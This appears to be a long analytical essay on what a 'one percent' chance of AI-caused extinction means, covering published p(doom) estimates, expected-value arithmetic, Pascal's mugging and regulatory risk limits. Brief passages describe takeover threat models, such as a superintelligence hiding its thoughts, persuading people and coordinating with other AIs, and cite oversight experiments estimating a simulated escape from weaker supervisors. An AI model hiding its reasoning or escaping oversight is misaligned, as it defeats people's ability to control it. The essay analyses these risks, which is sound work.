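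Each estimate must also assume that the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget. The third step, for example, concerns an AI that is much cleverer than its developers and has acquired the wrong goals despite their efforts. Such an AI would probably be unusually good at hiding its goals. If someone gives this step 30% because they think developers are generally good at finding faults in their systems, the right figure may be well above that.

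Adding steps tends to lower the estimate. Suppose someone replaces the third step with five safeguards that must all fail: the developer's tests, the monitoring of the AI in use, warnings from rival companies, action by a government, and an attempt to switch the AI off. To keep that step at 30%, each safeguard must have a 79% chance of failing, on average, once the ones before it have failed. People often feel that numbers this high are overconfident. If they write 70% instead, the chance that all five fail is only 17%, and the risk of catastrophe drops from 1.1% to 0.6% without any new evidence that the danger is smaller.

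Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his usual example comes from the statistician Nate Silver. In 2015, Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. Events with a 2% chance do happen, so the result alone doesn't prove Silver wrong. The flaw is that a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is evidently stronger than anyone thought at the start, and should have a much better than even chance at the fifth. (The same bias works in the other direction when someone lists everything that has to go right for humanity to survive. Five requirements at 70% each leave a 17% chance of survival.)

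A chain of steps also covers only one route to disaster. *Existential risk from AI survey results* points out that Carlsmith's estimate applies to one type of scenario and stops at 2070. AI might also help somebody make a weapon that kills everyone, or draw states into a war that nobody can stop. Gowers discusses a paper in which the mathematicians Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman try to classify all the ways AI could cause extinction. If five independent routes each have a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. Leaving a route out of the calculation has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and this always happens to routes that nobody has thought of.

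The method is good at showing where people disagree. Two people whose overall probabilities differ a hundredfold may find that they disagree only about whether developers would notice in time that an AI had the wrong goals, and can then argue about that.

### Estimates by individuals

Most of the figures in the news are one person's overall judgement. Hubinger, for example, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% in a post of 9 September 2026, which *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes in full. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, but is worried about later ones that improve themselves.

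Articles soon changed what the number meant. Maxwell's article adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post. With that condition, the figure is no longer the overall probability of extinction, because safeguards might be adequate. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortens the period from ten years to four, perhaps because Coxon had written "the end of the decade" in the post that Hubinger was answering. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) describes one employee's opinion as an admission by Anthropic.

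Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a much higher figure, about 50%, for the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he claims no precision for this estimate. He argues that a superintelligence could kill everyone with skills in hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other AI systems, and that companies already train AI for very similar abilities. This is a good reason to think a catastrophe is possible, but it is hard to see why it supports 50% rather than 20%.

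Christiano has given other assessments of the risk besides the figure he gave Patel for a takeover in the next year, and they are easy to confuse. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but he put no number on it. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes two estimates from his Toronto lecture in November. He said a takeover is "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Separately, he gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI will prevent people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. Wilkins's opening sentence combines these estimates, which makes it sound as though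 Christiano expects a coin flip over the next year or so whatever anyone does.

LeCun, on the other side, compares the risk with that of an asteroid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists this as a probability below 0.01%, but the comparison implies a far smaller one. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over a century, and the risk from AI over the same period at one in ten.

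| Person | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | 10 years | – | over 10% |
| Irving | AI kills everyone | – | – | about 50% |
| Christiano, to Patel | AI takeover | 1 year | – | nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, lecture | AI takeover | – | fastest possible development | about 50% |
| Christiano, lecture | Death, enslavement or serious disruption | 1 year | – | about 20% |
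| LeCun | Extinction | – | – | less than from an asteroid |

Hubinger and Irving may not disagree, because someone could believe that AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone by 2036 and a 50% chance of doing so eventually. Hubinger's 10% and the 10% that Christiano gave Patel describe different things, since people might survive a takeover, and one year is much shorter than ten. Christiano's 10% and 20% are compatible because the second includes disruption that falls short of a takeover. The two 50% estimates also differ, because Christiano's applies only if developers go as fast as they can, and it includes outcomes in which people survive.

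LeCun and Hubinger disagree about what machines will be able to do and whether people can keep them under control. At Ord's rate, an asteroid has about a one-in-ten-million chance of ending humanity in the next ten years, so Hubinger's estimate is at least a million times LeCun's, a gap too large for differences in definition to explain.

Lists of p(doom) values omit most of these details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 46% for Christiano, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post he put the chance of an AI takeover at only 22%. A reader who sees only the 46% and the 10% he gave Patel might think he has become less worried. PauseAI's list includes its founder, Joep Meindertsma, with a note that the 60% chance of avoiding disaster "consists largely of 'we can pause'". His estimate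 of the risk if nobody pauses must be far higher than 40%. His 40% would also fall if his campaign began to succeed, even if his view of the technology stayed the same.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They say a probability deserves trust when it comes from a record of similar events or from a well-tested theory, such as the one astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path. AI catastrophe has neither, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. They add that a government should not use a number that reasonable people can reject to justify restricting what people do.

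They also doubt that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions shows how accurately that person estimates very small risks, and the arithmetic supports this doubt. Tournaments commonly score a forecast by the square of its error, so lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. If an event has a true chance of 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, the hundredfold exaggeration adds only about 0.0001 to the score on average. A forecaster could exaggerate every small risk this much and still rank among the best.

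The usual reply is that someone who refuses to estimate the risk must still decide what to do, and that the decision implies an estimate. Suppose a minister would stop a laboratory's next training run if the risk of catastrophe were 10%, but says the risk is unknowable and lets the run go ahead. The minister has acted like someone who thinks the risk is below 10%.

This reply is correct, but it proves less than its users tend to think. The minister's choice implies only an upper limit on their estimate of the risk, which could be 9% or zero. Some decisions don't imply even a limit. Protecting AI systems from theft is probably worth the money whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies like this that make sense across a wide range of estimates. But an expensive measure such as a ban on superintelligence may be justified at 20% and not at 0.1%, so a government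 considering one has to judge whether the risk is above or below some threshold.

The objection applies to low estimates too. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that it is below one percent, and LeCun's comparison with asteroids is as poorly supported as Irving's 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against treating 5% as a measurement, but it does not justify treating the risk as zero. The minister still has to decide what to do when serious estimates fall both above and below one percent.

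### Where one percent comes from

The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was about a third of one percent among superforecasters, 3 percent among AI experts, and at least 5 percent among researchers in 2023. None of these surveys or tournaments produced a median of one percent for that outcome. The panel's 2026 answers do include one percent, but for an event that kills a tenth of humanity.

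In debate, one percent is a deliberately low figure. A campaigner who believes the risk is 30% would need hours to persuade a sceptical audience of that, and might fail. It is easier to ask the audience to suppose the risk is only one percent. If they agree that one percent is too high, they must also agree that 30% is, so the debate doesn't have to settle the real number.

Arguing that even a one percent risk is too high persuades only people who accept that the risk is at least one percent. It won't persuade LeCun, or the superforecaster who says 0.38%, unless the campaigner can also show that a smaller risk would be unacceptable. It also works against the campaigner because listeners tend to remember the number and forget that it was hypothetical. Someone who often hears "even one percent" may come to believe that worried researchers put the risk at one percent, when Hubinger's estimate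 is more than ten times as high.

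## What a one-percent chance amounts to

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If AI has a one-percent chance of killing them all, the expected number of deaths is 1% × 8.2 billion, or 82 million.

"Expected" is a slightly misleading word here, because 82 million deaths is not a possible outcome. In this example, either no one dies or all 8.2 billion people do, and 82 million is the average of those outcomes weighted by probability. If a hundred worlds like this one each took the risk, about one would lose everyone and the rest would lose no one. The average lets people compare different risks, such as a small chance of killing everyone and a large chance of killing a few.

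Gowers uses the same arithmetic to explain why he agreed to advise Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That agrees with the figure above if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, which would lower a 1% risk to 0.9%. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, a 1% risk would fall only to 0.999%, and the expected number of lives saved would be 82,000. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calls the first kind of cut an absolute reduction and the second a relative one.

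The figure of 82 million expected deaths also depends on the catastrophe killing everyone. If half of the one-percent risk is of takeovers that people survive, the figure falls to 41 million, which excludes whatever the survivors lose.

A one-percent risk of death is not extraordinary for one person. The Regulatory Review's *New Recommendations for Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions* puts a 40-year-old American's chance of dying within the year at about 19 in 10,000. One percent is therefore a little over five years of ordinary risk at that age, though ordinary deaths leave other people alive.

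### Once, every year or every attempt

If the risk in each period is r and there are N periods, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − r)^N

| Risk | Total |
|---|---|
| 1% once | 1% |
| 1% at each of five attempts | 4.9% |
| 1% a year for 50 years | 39.5% |
| 1% a year for 100 years | 63.4% |

The last two totals are below 50% and 100% because a later year's risk matters only if humanity has survived the earlier ones. A one-percent risk spread over a whole century is only about one in 10,000 a year.

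The formula assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful for AI. Suppose five laboratories each build a superintelligence, and each attempt looks like a 1% risk. If they all use similar methods, the real uncertainty may be about whether those methods are dangerous at all:

| Chance that the shared methods are dangerous | Risk per attempt if they are | Risk of the first attempt | Risk of all five |
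|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

The rows also differ in how much evidence a safe attempt provides about later ones. In the first row, five safe attempts provide none, so the sixth still carries a 1% risk. In the third, five safe attempts cut the risk of the sixth to about 0.03%, because dangerous methods would probably have caused a disaster by then.

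Assuming a constant yearly risk is just as questionable. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% risk over the next century, then convert that to 1.85% a decade. They acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away. One percent a year for a century reasonably describes a recurring danger, such as people using AI to make weapons. It makes less sense for the danger that the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, because much of that risk comes at once.

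### What would a society pay to avoid it?

Governments routinely put a monetary value on small risks of death. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to reduce their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life, which is different from the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death.

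*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies a value of $10 million per statistical life to AI. One percent of $10 million is $100,000, and US output is about $85,000 per person per year, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove a one-percent risk of death. The payment is large, but it protects perhaps forty more years of life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million, which would raise the payment to $142,000.

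However, the EPA uses these values for risk reductions of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, and one percent is ten times that. The amount people will pay can't stay proportional to the risk at every level, because hardly anyone could pay $10 million to escape certain death. Nobody knows how far from proportional it already is at one percent.

The $100,000 is also the price of removing the whole risk, and money may remove only part of it. Jones therefore built a model in which people choose how much to spend on safety before a single moment of danger. If they spend x, the remaining risk is:

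δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share that money can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In Jones's baseline, the danger comes after ten years, δ₀ is 1%, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of that removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%.

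| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% |

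Very effective spending lowers the total because less of it is enough. At a 0.1% risk, the best amount to spend is zero. That risk still means 8.2 million expected deaths, but this way of reducing it isn't worth the money, because the first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety. In the baseline, where the risk is ten times higher, it buys about $4.20 worth. By Jones's formula, the first dollar breaks even at a risk of about 0.24%.

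Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs, including risks from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is at least 1% of US output, or over $310 billion a year, which is far more than anyone spends now. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) put the figure at 10% of consumption or more every year, indefinitely, even when the probabilities in their model are 1%, though they assume in this comparison that the spending eliminates the risk.

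Jones's closest precedent is Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, prefers to compare AI with asteroids, which can also kill everyone. She roughly estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion to reduce the risk of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 expected lives, at about $0.75 million each. This is a tenth of the value Jones uses for the same ten-year horizon, and substituting it into his baseline reduces the optimal spending on AI risk to zero.

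Her figure describes what a government did, which doesn't settle Jones's question of what one should do. She suggests that voters may find such small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the work to each other because everyone benefits from a deflected asteroid. If either explanation is right, the government spent too little, and its spending doesn't show that the lives are worth less. But she says people may also regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, whereas Jones's calculation assumes that it is equally bad.

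Shulman and Thornley use more cautious inputs than Jones and reach a less dramatic conclusion. They consider measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost under $400 billion over a decade. They think these measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, with a heavy discount for the delay, those lives are worth $646 billion. The measures therefore pass an ordinary US cost-benefit test even if it gives no weight to foreigners and future generations.

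### People who do not exist yet

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, even though nearly as many people would die in the first war as in the second. He argued that survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second would end human history. Another reason to care about extinction is that it would end every tradition and project that earlier generations handed on.

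A person-affecting view judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses, so people who would never be born don't add to the harm. Under other views, they can outweigh everything else. When Jones counts just one future generation, the same size as the present one, his recommended spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. Nick Bostrom, whose calculation Thorstad examines, imagines a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. At a hundred years per life, that is 10^16 future lives. A one-percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of 100 trillion lives, over a million times the 82 million.

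Thorstad's objection is that humanity would also have to survive everything else. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, it would need an extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Keeping Bostrom's population but adding a constant risk in each later century changes the result completely:

| Extinction risk per century | Expected future lives | Expected loss from a 1% risk now |
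|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10^16 | 100 trillion |
| 1% | 99 billion | 990 million |
| 20% | 4 billion | 40 million |

If later centuries are as dangerous as some people think this one is, there is much less future to save. Those people usually answer that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk falls to almost nothing and stays there. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell adds that this needn't even be probable. If it has a 1% chance of being true, the expected number of future lives is still about 10^14.

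Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that nobody should assign a 1% chance to a claim without evidence. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. This would be terrible, but he would give it a probability below 10^−100. Yetter-Chappell replied that his own 1% was only an illustration, and that the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols. It surely is, but that doesn't establish that its probability is 1%.

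Shulman and Thornley have a more practical worry about basing the case for preventing catastrophe on future generations. If it would be an overwhelming loss for those generations never to exist, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk. It might also build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would not put up with this for long. Shulman and Thornley argue that most of the achievable reduction in risk comes from measures worth their cost to people alive now.

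### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge harm can justify almost anything. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his money by promising an enormous reward later. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying, but if he allows a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the promise is good, an offer of 10^18 happy days of life is worth a thousand expected days, and he should pay. If he becomes more doubtful, the mugger can raise the offer. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), where the name comes from, notes that a few symbols can describe numbers so vast that doubt may never grow enough to offset them.

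Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it recommends such gambles. One way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that this is sometimes justified because evidence is rarely precise enough to tell very small probabilities apart. But risks below a fixed cut-off can add up. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a British road without looking adds about 8 in a million to the chance of injury. Someone who ignored risks that small and crossed daily without looking for 70 years would have about an 18% chance of getting hurt.

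Does the argument about AI rest on the same trick? One percent is nowhere near a quadrillionth, and people guard against much smaller risks all the time:

| Probability | Expected deaths if everyone is at risk | A risk of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82 million | dying within about five years, for a 40-year-old American |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | an engine failing during an airline flight |
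| 1 in a million | 8,200 | dying on a 500-mile drive |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | – |

Pilots train for engine failures that most of them will never see, and drivers wear seat belts. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposes one in a million as a conservative threshold above which nobody should dismiss a risk as a Pascal's mugging, and calls one in ten billion "reasonably pascalian". Thorstad lists other cut-offs: one in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from Émile Borel, and 5 in 10^16 from Bradley Monton. One percent is a thousand times the highest of these. The risk of extinction could be a thousand times smaller than campaigners suppose and still be too large to ignore just because it is improbable.

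The comparison with aircraft assumes a known probability. Engineers have counted engine failures, while the one percent for AI comes from judgement. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people can reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 100, or 1 in 10,000 with practice, but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. So when the number is a guess, the reply probably stops working somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, though it still works for much smaller chances that come from good data. Thorstad's objection about carols applies to a campaigner who says only that nobody can prove the risk is below one percent. Campaigners have a much stronger case if they can give specific reasons why training might produce the wrong goals.

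The chance of a catastrophe also differs from the chance that a particular action prevents it. An effective worldwide ban could remove most of a one-percent risk. Thorstad quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's suggestion that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If that catastrophe would kill everyone, the spending saves 82,000 expected lives, at about $12,000 each. A $1,000 donation to the same work would have only a one-in-100-billion chance of averting the catastrophe. Judged alone, the donation looks like a case of Pascal's mugging, but so does a single vote in a very large election.

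Counting only people who are alive gives some protection against Pascal's mugging, because the stakes can't exceed 8.2 billion lives. An action with less than a one-in-8.2-billion chance of making a difference then saves less than one expected life. Including people in the distant future removes that protection. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses plausible claims about the long-term future to argue that Pascal's descendant should buy him a pint. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives at stake, a one-in-100-trillion chance that the pint saves humanity is worth a hundred expected lives.

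### An amount or a limit?

People use "one percent" to mean two different things. For Jones it is an amount of expected harm, so half a percent is half as bad, reducing a risk from 3% to 2% is worth about as much as reducing it from 1% to zero, and large enough benefits could outweigh a risk of any size. In the campaigners' fourth premise, one percent is a limit, and a developer who exceeds it acts impermissibly even if the expected benefits are greater than the expected deaths.

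An EPA cost-benefit test sets no such limit. A policy passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Even without an extinction, the people who earn the most from superintelligence are a tiny fraction of those who would bear the risk.

Growiec and Prettner derive a limit on acceptable risk by weighing AI's potential benefits against its harms. In their baseline scenario, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, and society should build it only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. That limit depends on their assumptions about growth and the value of the future. Jones found in 2024 that much larger risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. But if people have a right not to have others gamble with their lives, a higher growth forecast doesn't by itself entitle developers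 to take a larger risk.

A limit also needs a defined scope. If it allows one percent per product, a company could release ten systems, each with an independent 0.5% chance of killing everyone, and stay within the limit. The total risk would be 4.9%.

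## One percent against the risks that regulators allow

Campaigners who treat one percent as a limit usually defend it by pointing to other industries. They argue that no airline or power company may run a one-percent risk of killing bystanders, so no AI company should run a one-percent risk of killing everyone. PauseAI publishes a list of risk estimates and tells its readers not to let AI companies "gamble with our future", whatever number they favour.

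People often make this argument by asking about aeroplanes. In *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, Mike repeats a friend's question about whether readers would put their families on a plane with "a 1% risk of blowing up". Almost nobody would. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so at that rate about a thousand would blow up daily.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines the family in a taxi instead. A bridge is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström acknowledges that releasing a new AI model could bring far greater benefits than saving five minutes, but it puts eight billion lives at stake instead of four, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and the taxi driver at least asks the passengers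 first. He thinks these differences give an AI company even more reason for restraint than the driver has. That seems right about the number of lives and the lack of permission, but large benefits weigh against restraint, since people do take serious risks when they have enough to gain.

### The limits and their units

Regulators have put numbers on some of these risks, in units that don't match:

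| Activity | Limit | Harm it covers | How far one percent exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear site, one person | 1 in 10,000 a year | Any one person dies in an accident | 100 times, if the whole risk falls in one year |
| British nuclear site, many people | 1 in 100,000 a year | An accident kills 100 or more | 1,000 times, on the same assumption |
| US nuclear plant | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year | An average person nearby dies promptly | 20,000 times, on the same assumption |
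| Airliner | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | A failure prevents safe flight and landing | 1 million times, on a ten-hour flight |
| US rocket launch, one person | 1 in a million per launch, for each hazard | Death or serious injury | 10,000 times |
| US rocket launch, whole public | 0.0001 expected casualties per launch | Deaths and serious injuries | 820 billion times, if everyone dies |

The British figures come from the 2026 draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR considers risks above these levels unacceptable. Its inspectors stop pressing for improvements when the risk is below 1 in a million for one person and 1 in 10 million for 100 or more deaths. The American goal for nuclear plants comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which expresses it as a fraction of other accident risks. The conversion in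 the table assumes that about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year.

ONR's nuclear risk levels help inspectors decide where to look but have no legal status, and the NRC's nuclear goals are a policy statement, not law. The launch limits are binding, and under eCFR's *Safety criteria* an operator may start a flight only if the risks to the public meet them. PolicyRisk gives the current limit for the public as a whole, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives the limit for one person.

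Several works on AI, including *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite the airliner figure, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in 1988. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts it to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of non-stop flying. That makes airliners sound safer than the limit requires, because engineers apply the limit to each possible failure separately. The usual derivation starts from crash records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, a tenth of them caused by system failures. Engineers divided that tenth among roughly a hundred possible failures. The limit therefore allows all system failures together to cause an accident about once in ten million hours. By that standard, a one-percent risk on a ten-hour flight is 10,000 times too high, rather than the million times implied by the limit for a single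 failure.

A one-percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is at the British boundary for risk to one person but ten times the boundary for accidents that kill 100 or more. But ONR tells inspectors not to accept a period of heightened risk just because the average over a longer period is small. A company that takes the whole one-percent risk on the day it switches on a superintelligence therefore could not justify it by averaging it over the decades before and after.

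Some of these limits don't carry over to AI, which has no equivalent of a flight-hour. None of these regulators has a category for events that kill everyone, and the highest British category starts at 100 deaths. If that limit tightened in proportion to the number of people killed, the limit for 8.2 billion deaths would be about one in 8 trillion a year, and nobody could ever check whether AI met it. The campaigners are right that one percent is far outside normal practice, but existing regulations don't provide the correct limit for extinction.

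### Three in a million, or one in three million?

The closest thing to a precedent comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the rest of the atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an interview with Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer got quite excited and took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile did the calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

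Teller then had Emil Konopinski examine the problem more thoroughly. A fire can spread through the air only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin found that the losses were always greater, even on generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes them as finding it "disquieting" that the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains at very high temperatures. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their reassurance that only bombs much larger than those then being considered could reach such temperatures.

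Their report dates from 1946, a year after the Trinity test, although Häggström says the test went ahead despite the report's closing statement that further work was "highly desirable". Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the matter beforehand.

The limit attributed to Compton appeared in 1959, in a magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, and later writers give it differently:

- Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* has Compton deciding to proceed only if the chance was below three in a million.
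- Horgan has him approving the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million, and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) repeats this.
- *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students, gives less than 3 in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal.

The largest of these figures is 90 times the smallest. Buck probably wrote three in a million, since "slightly less" makes more sense as a comparison with a preset limit than as the result of a calculation. One percent is over 3,000 times as high as three in a million.

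Compton may never have set such a limit. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Nautilus notes that many of the quotations in Buck's interview repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

The episode is better evidence of the kind of proof the physicists wanted. They looked for a physical reason why the fire could not spread, and found one. Similarly, ONR says a plant's operator should show that the worst radioactive releases are either physically impossible or extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". Nobody has an argument of that quality that superintelligence will not cause a catastrophe.

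### Tegmark's constant and Russell's limits

In 2025, Tegmark told The Guardian that AI companies should calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence, before anyone releases one. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He hoped that a figure several companies agreed on would create the political will for global safety rules. He calculated the probability himself as 90%.

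Tegmark and his students suggest in their paper how such a calculation might work. They had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in simple games, such as spotting a flaw hidden in a program or judging a debate in which one side argues for a falsehood. They then estimated how well supervision would work with a gap of 400 Elo points between the models, enough to make the stronger a ten-to-one favourite in a direct contest. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% in the debates and 9.4% in a simulated escape, so the constant could be about 48% or 91%, depending on the game. They say the games are simplified and that more realistic tests are needed before anyone treats the result as an estimate of the risk of losing control.

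They also define a "control half-life", the time until the chance of still being in control falls to half. If each occasion on which control could fail carries a 1% risk, the half-life is 69 occasions, which is 69 years if they come yearly and less than six years if they come monthly.

Companies should publish such calculations, mainly so that outsiders can challenge the assumptions. But the physicists could use laws that hold at any temperature, whereas anyone estimating a Compton constant has to extrapolate from weak AI systems to much stronger ones. The estimate also doesn't establish how high a probability is too high.

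Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, proposes a limit. In an interview reproduced as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in ten million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He argues that the acceptable chance of extinction must be lower, between one in 100 million and one in a billion. By that standard, a one percent chance in a single year would be one million to ten million times too high.

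Russell said that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which fits his limits only if the yearly risk is 0.1%. The same interview includes estimates of 10 to 25% from the heads of AI companies. If all of that risk fell in one year, it would be at least ten million times his limits.

Russell's starting point is also stricter than nuclear practice. The NRC has long used 1 in 10,000 a year as its benchmark for damage to a reactor's core, because a core can melt without killing anyone if the building around it holds. One in ten million is closer to ONR's target for accidents that kill 100 or more people. Applying Russell's reduction to 1 in 10,000 gives a limit for extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. One percent is still at least a thousand times that limit.

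Ord estimates that asteroids and comets carry an existential risk of about one in 100 million a year, the same as the looser of Russell's limits. Russell would therefore let AI companies add about as much danger as asteroids already do, which seems a fairly natural limit. However, that risk amounts to only 82 expected deaths a year worldwide, fewer than plenty of ordinary industries cause. Anyone who cares only about expected deaths should find Russell's limits much too strict. The limits make sense if extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, or if companies need some kind of permission before they endanger everyone.

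### Permission, profit and second chances

ONR tolerates a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 a year for nuclear workers, ten times its limit for the public. A one-percent risk in a year is ten times even the workers' limit. Workers chose the job and are paid for it, unlike the people living nearby. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from dangers that others impose on them.

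The aeroplane question is therefore too favourable to AI companies, because a passenger can choose not to fly, whereas nobody can opt out of a world with superintelligence. People at home under the flight path would be a closer comparison.

Asking everyone's permission doesn't work either. Following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, Häggström argues that if each person had a veto, nobody could build anything that affects many people, but that without one, people cannot opt out and so have not given informed consent in the medical sense. He concludes that AI companies need collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know something about it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

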